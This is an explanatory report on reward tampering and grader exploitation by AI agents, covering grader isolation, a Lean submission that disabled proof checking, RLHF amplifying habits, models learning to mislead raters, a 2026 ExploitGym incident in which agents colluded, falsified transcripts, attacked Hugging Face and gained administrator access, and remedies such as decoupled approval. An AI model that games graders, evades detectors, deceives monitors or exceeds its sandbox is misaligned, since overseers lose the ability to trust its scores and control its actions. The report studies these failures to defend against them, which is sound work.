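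A separate environment for the grader would have done the most. Zheng and colleagues considered four kinds of exposure:

- the agent sees protected information
- the agent alters files that belong to the grader
- undeclared material enters the grading
- the score comes from a source the agent controls

For each kind, separation would have closed the routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Running the agent without administrator rights would have closed about half of the routes for the first two kinds, while cutting off the network would have closed about 2%.

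Two weaknesses remained no matter what the researchers isolated. Some graders counted a crash or a timeout as a pass, and some had criteria that a bad solution could meet. Keeping the agent away from the grader doesn't fix either weakness, because both come from how the grader scores what it receives.

Isolating the grader also cannot block all of the agent's influence, because the grader has to receive the agent's work. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose core program checks every step of a proof. The grader ran separately and rebuilt the submitted proof from scratch. But the submission contained a setting that switched off the core check, and an invalid proof received full marks. The agent influenced its score through the file it submitted, without tampering with the grader itself, much as an unblinded researcher's bias can reach a blinded committee through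 a written summary.

Another agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. A different agent solved the task honestly and got the same score. The grader could not have told the two agents apart, because the submitted file contained no record of how the agent had produced it.

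Zheng and colleagues therefore also record what happens during a run, including which files the agent accesses and what the grader receives. In a test on 144 runs, their system declined to judge 18 and judged 96% of the rest correctly, though it wrongly flagged three honest runs. A language model was right 36% of the time when given only the agent's transcript and the result. The researchers chose tasks where inspecting the files beforehand could not show whether a run was honest, so both methods might do better on other tasks.

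The timing of the cheating is another reason to keep continuous records. In these runs, the typical first attempt came 60% of the way through, after much legitimate work. Huang and colleagues found the first sign at a median of 71%. Checking the files at the start would have revealed the opportunity to cheat, but not whether the agent used it.

### A model's answers as its own reward data

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number *r*, so that the numbers predict people's choices:

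probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Further training makes answers with a high *r* more common. Raters can compare only the answers the model writes, so the kinds of answers it tends to write affect what the reward model learns.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated the danger by giving a model a harmless habit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that did not, in roughly equal numbers. They used GPT-4.1 in place of human raters to rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, then paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst.

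In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human raters gave similar results, at 36% and 1.3%. Neither result shows that the raters preferred the word itself. When GPT-4.1 compared answers that were otherwise alike, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time.

The reward model nevertheless learned to favour the word. Given pairs with similar content, it scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 77% of cases, with an average reward of 5.84 against 5.23. For a gap of 0.61, the formula above predicts that raters would choose that answer about 65% of the time. Training on these preferences raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

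The researchers also left the model unchanged and picked the answer with the highest reward out of 16, which raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same procedure amplified nine other habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements about the model preserving itself.

In medicine this is called confounding. The word and the quality occurred together, as a treatment and mild disease might in a study without randomisation, so the raters' choices could not separate them. Blinding the raters would not have helped, because they had no bias towards the word. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the habit did not spread. When answers with the word were even slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%.

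A distorted reward explains only part of the effect. The habit also spread when the researchers used four outside reward models that did not favour the word, because the better answers were the ones that contained it. To test the distorted reward alone, they used it to train two models that lacked the habit. Mentions of AI rose much less in these models, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

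The attempted remedies mostly reduced bias but also limited quality. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features kept the share of answers mentioning AI to at most 59% and 67%, but the answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, answers won more than 90% of the time, but by then the share mentioning AI had climbed to 100%. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model largely suppressed mentions of AI by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

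Hahm and colleagues also tested for the habit directly by checking whether a model's answers to a prompt fell into two clusters with different rewards. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary one. Its false positive rate was 56%, so it is not yet practical as a detector. Comparing answers that differ only in the suspect trait would separate that trait from quality, but developers would first have to know which trait to suspect.

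The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and habit, and it is still unclear whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter. If it does, a model can influence its reward without aiming to and without anyone corrupting the data.

### Persuading the grader

In the experiment with the word "AI", the raters correctly identified the better answers. But training can also teach a model to exploit raters' mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after RLHF. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems.

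Raters approved answers that looked right, whether or not they were, so training favoured whatever made answers look right, even though nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Raters with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors, so the effect may differ in size with other raters.

An agent can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Phan and colleagues point out that human ratings can reward answers that match the user's opinions at the expense of truth. They measured this tendency by asking agents for a probability with and without a hint of what the user believed or stood to gain. The hint moved the nine agents' estimates by 9% to 35% of the distance they could have moved. Current models therefore still defer to users, though this test does not measure how well they can fool a rater.

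Training runs now often use models as graders, and agents adapt to these graders too. Phan and colleagues describe a run that Anthropic rolled back in 2026 because the agents had learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. They had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

Huang and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from learning why a grader rejected its work. They told agents to cheat and to avoid detection by a panel of three language models, which saw only the submitted code and the reported score. Each agent had up to five attempts at a task. At least one cheat got past the panel in 41% of 79 combinations of model and task when the agent received the panel's reasons and the history of its attempts, compared with 20% when it received only a rejection.

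These agents had instructions to evade the panel, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents would do so unprompted. The count also depends on other language models to confirm each cheat, so it would exclude any that fooled both panels. But the comparison shows a drawback of explaining a verdict to the party being assessed.

### How selection magnifies a grader's errors

A grader that is nearly always right can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers if right answers are rare. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts and nearly all are wrong, a grader that passes every right answer and 3% of wrong ones will pass about 30 wrong answers, which may be more than the number of right ones.

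| | 10% of attempts are right | 1% of attempts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all rewarded | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 990 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 27 | 30 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | 21% | 75% |

If *p* is the share of attempts that are right and *f* is the share of wrong answers that pass, then:

share of rewarded answers that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

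The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even when the test is good. To keep wrong answers at 21% of the answers it passes on the harder task, the grader would have to pass only 0.27% of wrong answers, one-eleventh of its current rate.

The effect of these rewards on training depends on the kind of error. If the grader passes a random 3% of wrong answers, a right answer is still 33 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. Training will be slow and noisy but will favour right answers.

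Now suppose the grader always passes one particular kind of wrong answer, which makes up 3% of the wrong answers at the start. That kind earns a reward as reliably as a right answer does. If training makes both kinds of answer more common at the same rate, the agent's answers will all pass by the end, but about 75% of them will be wrong. The grader's error rate on wrong answers will have risen from 3% to 100%, although the grader hasn't changed.

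In a clinical trial, a hopeful assessor's errors consistently lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out as a careless assessor's random errors tend to.

In the extreme case, nobody can solve the task, so *p* is zero and every reward goes to a wrong answer or a cheat.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI encountered this case in July 2026, when it tested agents on ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible by the intended method. OpenAI says in its 2026 technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

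The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

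Within hours of the first message, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected this to fail, because they thought a grader would read their transcripts to see how they got the flags. They spent much of the following days dealing with this supposed check. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others tried to alter their transcripts or the grading itself. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn how the scorer behaved.

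The check did not exist. As METR understands it, an agent could have submitted a generated flag and received the credit.

OpenAI says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs and learn from them how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the messages better, since the agents could already generate the flags and many were confident that their tasks were impossible. The agents may have had both motives, though, because agents did download private benchmark material during the attack.

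METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that this analysis was misleading.

The accounts also differ about the transcripts. METR found false records of the agents' actions in at least 96 of the transcripts it reviewed, and all of these records appeared to be small tests of the technique. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements conflict unless those logs are different from the transcripts METR received. In both accounts, the agents were trying to deceive automated graders, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

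METR's investigation covered events up to July 13. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems, some of them by using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says the agents also obtained credentials for the services that manage its secrets and access rights, and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

This behaviour probably arose because training had rewarded similar conduct. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model that drove most of the attack and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the copy, submitted the code as its own and received a reward. In other tasks, agents earned rewards after probing systems outside their assignment, and this probing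 also increased during one of the runs. Training on a flawed score would produce such increases, but they do not prove that the rewards were the cause.

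## Decoupled approval: learning from feedback on an action not taken

In the training runs that OpenAI reviewed, an agent was scored after it acted, so its action could affect the score. Decoupled approval, a form of the decoupled feedback introduced earlier, breaks the link between an action and its own score. An agent may still be able to influence the grader, but under certain conditions training no longer rewards it for doing so.

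### Why an agent can't correct a corrupt reward alone

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every state (every situation the agent can be in) a true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is.

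If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can reliably learn the true rewards. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking a cake. The sensor may be accurate, or it may turn every true reward *r* into 1 − *r*, in which case the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.4 for the cake.

| What the robot does | True reward if the sensor is accurate | True reward if the sensor reverses everything |
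|---|---|---|
| Always showers | 1 | 0 |
| Always bakes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Splits its time equally | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot observes the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both, and the true rewards it would get in the two cases always add up to 1. An agent's shortfall is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows which case it is in. Everitt and colleagues use this pairing to prove that every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall any agent could have. The robot achieves this minimum by splitting its time, which gives it a shortfall of 0.2 in either case instead of a possible 0.4.

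An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still fail badly, even when it knows that at most two states are corrupt and that good states are plentiful. It learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts the reading in the shower.

Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. In a simple example with two states, each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback the agent receives there.

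| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the matching observations could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. More generally, when at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it observes that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states and takes the majority value. For example, seven observing states are enough when three states are corrupt. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so this condition fails if any corruption is possible.

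This result assumes that the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. A person who is wrong about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote can't correct the error, just as agreement among assessors can't correct for a hope they all share. The result also assumes that the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions can alter it.

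### Separating the query from the action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, decouple the action instead of the state. Feedback on random states can be wasteful, since the agent may seldom visit them. Their agent therefore asks about the state it is in, but about an action that it has drawn separately from the one it takes. The model has four parts:

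- The **query**, *k*, is the action that the agent asks a supervisor to rate in the current state, *s*.
- The **true feedback**, δ(*s*, *k*), is the supervisor's uncorrupted rating of that action.
- The **corruption function**, *c*, alters the rating. Its effect can depend on *s*′, the state that the agent reached by taking its actual action.
- The **observed feedback**, *d* = *c*(*s*′, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)), is the rating that the training algorithm receives.

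In approval feedback, the supervisor considers an action's expected consequences when rating it. The agent can therefore choose the action it expects the supervisor to rate highest now, without planning for later ratings. Researchers call this myopic optimisation.

Arbitrary corruption would make learning impossible here too. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds some amount to the rating, and that this amount depends on the state reached but not on the query:

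*d* = δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′)

This assumption holds for a button that adds ten points to the next rating, whatever the rating is about. It still holds however many points the agent can make the button add.

### How the corruption cancels out

Policy-gradient methods train an agent by adjusting the numbers that define its policy, written θ. For a neural network, these are its weights. The policy gives each action *k* a probability π(*k* | *s*) in state *s*. Each step of the decoupled version runs as follows:

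1. The agent observes the current state, *s*.
2. It draws an action *a* from its policy, and independently draws a query *k* from the same policy.
3. It takes action *a*, which leads to state *s*′, and receives the observed rating *d* of the query.
4. The algorithm changes θ to θ + α*d*∇log π(*k* | *s*).

In the last line, α sets the size of the change, and ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction to move θ to make the queried action more likely. A high rating makes that action more common. The action taken does not appear in the update. If the agent always asked about the action it was taking, so that *k* = *a*, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

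We can see why tampering gains nothing from the average update. Leaving out α, it is E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′)) *g*(*k*)], where *g*(*k*) is ∇log π(*k* | *s*) and E is the average over everything that might happen at this step.

1. Multiplying out gives E[δ(*s*, *k*) *g*(*k*)] + E[*c*(*s*′) *g*(*k*)]. The second term contains all the corruption.
2. The corruption depends on the action taken, and *g*(*k*) depends on the query. The agent drew these independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, E[*c*(*s*′)] × E[*g*(*k*)].
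3. The average of *g*(*k*) is zero. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, weighting each *g*(*k*) by its probability and adding up gives the sum of ∇π(*k* | *s*) over all actions. That is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1 and so cannot change.
4. The corruption term is therefore zero, and the average update is E[δ(*s*, *k*) *g*(*k*)], exactly what uncorrupted ratings would produce.

An inflated rating still makes the action the agent asked about more likely and the others less likely, but these changes cancel out over all the queries the agent might have drawn. In ordinary training, the second step of the proof fails because the action that causes the corruption also receives the inflated rating.

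Drawing the query independently works much like random assignment in a trial. It spreads the inflated ratings evenly across honest and dishonest queries, so the inflation cancels out, as an assessor's generosity does when it is the same for both groups.

The proof doesn't require the supervisor to recognise tampering. Rohin Shah gives an example in the Alignment Newsletter of a personal assistant whose user's ratings are stored in a file. When the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the user only has to notice that this wouldn't help with the assistant's job, and doesn't have to work out that it would also corrupt the ratings.

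The proof covers the average update at a single step. For neural networks, Uesato and colleagues cannot prove that a long series of such updates ends at the best policy, though the same is true of ordinary policy gradients even without corruption.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either work honestly or tamper. The supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating given at that step.

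| Action taken | Action queried | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Work | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

In standard learning, only the first and last rows apply, because the agent is always rated on the action it has just taken. Working gets a rating of 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

Decoupled learning uses all four. If *p* is the chance that the agent took the tampering action, a query about work receives 1 + 10*p* on average and a query about tampering receives 10*p*. With *p* at 0.2, these are 3 and 2. Work receives 1 more than tampering whatever *p* is, so training makes tampering less common.

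The result changes if tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. Work then receives an average rating of 1 and tampering 10*p*, so tampering is rated higher once *p* exceeds 0.1. On average, an agent that starts below this threshold will learn to tamper less, and one that starts above it will learn to tamper more. In general, the threshold is the honest action's true lead divided by the extra that tampering adds to its own rating. If tampering added 100, the agent would have to start with *p* below 0.01 to learn to tamper less.

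Not every departure from the assumption is this damaging:

| Effect of tampering on the rating | Average for work | Average for tampering | Work is ahead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any rating | 1 + 10*p* | 10*p* | Always |
| Replaces any rating with 10 | 1 + 9*p* | 10*p* | *p* is below 1 |
| Swaps the two ratings | 1 − *p* | *p* | *p* is below 0.5 |
| Adds 10 to ratings of tampering only | 1 | 10*p* | *p* is below 0.1 |

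Uesato and colleagues call actions of the last kind self-aggrandizing, and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings because it rules these actions out. Influence over people often works this way. For example, an assistant that gets its user hooked on games may raise the user's ratings of suggestions to play games without changing the user's other ratings. They suspect that decoupling could still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, as they are below the threshold in the example, but leave the proof to later work.

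### Why Q-learning needs a correction

A Q-learning agent stores an estimate of each action's value, called its Q-value, and mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value. In the decoupled version, the agent again chooses its action and its query independently, and moves the query's Q-value towards the observed rating. The agent can still learn to tamper, even when the corruption is the same for every query.

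The reason is confounding by the agent's policy, which changes during training and at any moment determines both how often the agent tampers and how often it asks about tampering. Suppose training has two equally long phases, and the agent in the worked example picks tampering 90% of the time in one phase and 10% of the time in the other, for both actions and queries.

| | Average rating of work | Average rating of tampering |
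|---|---|---|
| Phase with 90% tampering | 10 | 9 |
| Phase with 10% tampering | 2 | 1 |
| All queries together | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Both phases weighted equally | 6 | 5 |

Work is rated 1 higher than tampering in each phase. But most queries about tampering come from the phase when ratings are inflated, and most queries about work come from the other phase, so tampering looks far better overall. Meta-epidemiological studies avoid a similar error by comparing blinded with unblinded trials only within the same meta-analysis.

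Uesato and colleagues correct for this by dividing each update by the query's probability. Queries that the current policy seldom makes then produce larger updates, which has the effect shown in the table's last row. They prove that, with this correction, the difference between two actions' Q-values converges to the difference between their true ratings. Policy gradients need no separate correction because ∇log π already divides by the query's probability.

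They ran this two-action example 100 times for each method, starting from random Q-values. With the correction, the agent favoured honest work at least 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and when it received ratings of its own actions, it never did. Agents that were unlikely to tamper at the start often learned honest work even without the correction. The policy-gradient version succeeded in 95 runs and failed only from starting points where the agent hardly ever tried honest work.

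### Tests in REALab

A two-action example is much simpler than the tasks that agents are trained on. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to study tampering by agents that have to see and move. Feedback passes through registers, each storing a number as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. Moving one block changes the next rating, and moving the other changes that rating and every later one.

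Uesato and colleagues mainly used a task called Unlock Door. The agent earns 1 point for each small apple it collects in a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points, but collecting that apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

The ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. It rated each action by how much better the action was than the average action in that state, without accounting for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

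| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, rating of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, rating of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
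| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often, but the decoupled Q-learning agent tampered somewhat more, perhaps because the correction is less effective when a neural network estimates the Q-values.

Most of the improvement over standard learning came from switching from rewards to myopic approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%. Decoupling reduced it further, to 12% or 6%. An agent that learned from ratings of its own actions gathered apples as intended until it came across a register, threw the register to raise its rating, and went back to the apples. It had no reason to look for registers because it did not plan for later ratings. *MONA* (2025) later used the same combination of one-step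 optimisation and far-sighted approval against multi-step reward hacking.

The comparison with standard learning also favours the approval agents because their ratings came from a network that could already do the task, whereas the standard agent had to learn it from the apples. The fairest test of decoupling therefore compares the two kinds of approval agent. Each result averages only two training runs, but these agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the drops from 18% to 6% and from 26% to 12% are unlikely to be due to chance. The policy-gradient agents' scores of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to show a difference.

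The agent penalised for detected tampering shows why detection alone may not be enough. The researchers trained a second network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that was not in its training data. They then used this detector to penalise a new agent during training and to end any episode in which it detected tampering with high confidence. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The penalty had made the detector part of the score, so training could exploit the detector's errors too. Decoupling instead removes the reward for tampering, whether or not the tampering is detected.

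Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The network that gave the ratings for this task had learned to avoid tampering. Every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard learning. If the supervisor gives tampering low ratings, or opportunities to tamper are far from the best route, myopic approval may be enough.

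By contrast, decoupling made a large difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, where the corruptions were larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of the supervising agent's true reward in every environment, while the agent that received ratings of its own actions did so in 35% of them.

These experiments support the theory, and REALab extends it a little, because Uesato and colleagues say that corruption there does not strictly satisfy their assumption. But pushing a block is a crude way to tamper, and no agent in these tests could persuade its supervisor of anything.

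### What decoupling costs

The proof concerns the average update, and single updates can be far from it. In the worked example with *p* at 0.2 and a policy with one adjustable number, the logarithm of the odds of tampering, the average update lowers this number by 0.16 (before multiplying by α). The standard deviation of the updates is 1.8, compared with 0.08 if the ratings were uncorrupted, so the agent would need about 500 times as many steps to average out the noise equally well. The noise shrinks as the agent tampers less, so it is worst for an agent that already tampers often.

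The agents in REALab could train for roughly 100 million steps because a network supplied the ratings. People could not rate that many actions. Other methods that learn from approval have needed much less feedback. Uesato and colleagues cite agents that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human feedback, but those agents did not use decoupling.

A supervisor may also find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they have to imagine the result of an action the agent only asks about, whereas they could watch what happens if the agent took it. An assessor in a clinical trial examines the patient after the treatment, but this supervisor is more like a doctor judging a treatment the patient won't receive.

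The theory also assumes that the supervisor foresees consequences well enough for the highest-rated action to be the best one in the long run. In REALab, the network's training on the task made this roughly true. For a person supervising a robot, whether it holds depends on what counts as an action. Few people could say whether a small change in a motor's current is a good idea, but most could rate a plan to go to the kitchen. Larger actions are easier to rate, but they also make decoupling more important, since a single one may include a long series of movements that ends in tampering.

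Decoupling does not correct a supervisor's honest mistakes. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment would probably have accepted the convincing wrong answers even if the model had never submitted them as its own, and a decoupled algorithm would then have trained the model to write more of them.

Shah raises a different objection, that REALab resets after every episode and so undoes any tampering. Outside a simulation, the damage may be permanent. If an agent rewrites the program that records its ratings even once while exploring, it makes little difference that training won't reinforce the action. Shah thinks decoupling is more useful when each act of tampering does little harm. He adds that a future system that reasons about its incentives before acting, rather than learning by trial and error, might never tamper if it had nothing to gain. He compares this with current-reward-function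 optimisation, in which an agent judges its plans by the reward function as it stands before any tampering.

### Rating an action before the agent takes it

A more direct solution is for the supervisor to rate each action before the agent carries it out, so that the action cannot affect its own rating. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to explain the idea behind decoupled approval, but consider it impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval lets the agent keep acting and the supervisor rate queries later.

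Unlike decoupling, checking in advance lets the supervisor refuse an action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Trial without Error* that, at the time of writing, the only way to prevent every catastrophe while an agent learned by trial and error was to have a person ready to intervene. A veto can prevent the kind of permanent damage that Shah describes, which a low rating after the event would come too late to stop.

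Paul Christiano, whose work on approval Uesato and colleagues build on, proposed a compromise that requires less human review. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the agent carries out most of the actions it proposes, but the system occasionally sends a proposal to a person to score instead. The agent never carries out a scored proposal, so carrying out an action cannot influence that action's score. Training makes the agent propose actions that would score well if a person reviewed them. However, people cannot veto the actions the agent does take.

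Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* suggests a chance of review as low as 0.001%, or about ten reviews per million decisions. With so few reviews, one person could oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. Each machine has to predict what the person would have said about all its other decisions, so it may still go wrong if it predicts badly.

In all of these schemes, the supervisor has to look at what the agent proposes. Christiano warns that a capable agent might find proposals that compromise the reviewer's judgement or software merely by being read. Rating an action before it happens prevents its execution from influencing the rating, but the description can still influence it. Decoupled approval has the same problem wherever the agent can choose how to word its queries, because a persuasive query raises only its own rating, as do the self-aggrandizing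 actions that the proof for decoupled approval excludes.

A system could also combine the approaches, learning from decoupled ratings in general and waiting for permission before doing anything irreversible. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes the second part, with sufficiently capable systems requesting human approval before any important decision. This would take far less of people's time than approving every step, but in the talk's version the model itself enforces the limit, so the limit protects against tampering only if the model recognises that an action is consequential and requests approval.

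## Objectives that ignore the agent's influence on its score

Decoupled approval changes which action the supervisor rates. Related proposals change what the agent tries to maximise, so that it gains nothing by altering its score. This matters most for agents that plan ahead, because they may work out, without trying it, that tampering would raise their score.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

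Researchers use causal influence diagrams to check whether an objective gives an agent a reason to tamper. These diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, the rewards it tries to maximise as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer's decision can't change it, so there is no incentive to control it. In general, an agent can have an incentive to control something, *X*, only if a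 chain of arrows runs through it:

decision → *X* → reward

A more exact test for an incentive is whether the expected reward would change if *X* alone took the value it would have had under a different decision. Suppose the average mark is 70 when the lecture is in the room. Going online would reduce attendance, which would lower the average by 8 marks, but it would also let students replay the lecture, which would raise the average by 5. If the lecture stayed in the room but attendance fell to its online level, the average would be 62, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance.

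An arrow means that one thing may affect another, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible, though a missing path rules one out. The arrows also have to show real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same data whatever the agent does, but only one diagram in each pair shows the incentives correctly.

Later work has extended the diagrams to several agents and used them to model deception and manipulation, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) applies the diagrams to agents built on language models.

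### Two places to tamper

Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to separate two kinds of reward tampering:

action → reward function → reward

action → information the reward function receives → reward

Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. An agent does this when it rewrites its evaluation script or dodges a correction its user was about to make. Input tampering leaves the program unchanged but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. NVIDIA's altered clock is also input tampering, since the formula for the score was intact but received a false time.

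### Judging plans by today's reward function

The remedy for reward function tampering is current-reward-function optimisation, the approach mentioned earlier in which an agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. If *S* is a state, Θ is a reward function and the agent is choosing at time *k*, the two objectives are:

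standard agent: *R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

current-reward-function agent: *R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Their running example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The agent can step on one switch that reverses the reward for rocks and another that reverses the reward for diamonds. If it visits the user, the user corrects both. Here are three plans in a simplified version with one rock and one diamond:

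| Plan | Judged by the function in force at the end | Judged by today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the rock | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond switch and gather both | 2 | 0 |
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent flips the switch and gathers everything. An agent that judges plans by its current function gains nothing from flipping the switch, because that function would still count the diamond against the plan.

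Unfortunately, the current function also gives correction a low score. The agent foresees that after visiting the user it would gather the diamond, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, leaving the designer's mistake uncorrected.

To prevent this, the agent can plan as if today's reward function would guide all its later actions, even though it won't. It then expects to gather the rock whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting. Once the user has corrected the function, the agent gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

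An agent with no reason to avoid correction may also have no reason to avoid damage. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an earlier proof that an agent that disregards changes to its own goals may change them out of indifference.

The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

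Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a training method. It works as follows:

1. The agent has an experience whose reward differs from what its learned model of the reward predicted.
2. The algorithm trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's present reward model and value estimates.
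4. It keeps the experience only if learning from it would not lower that score.

In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. An ordinary agent learned to exploit the switch. With the check, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward in this task, three other grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks.

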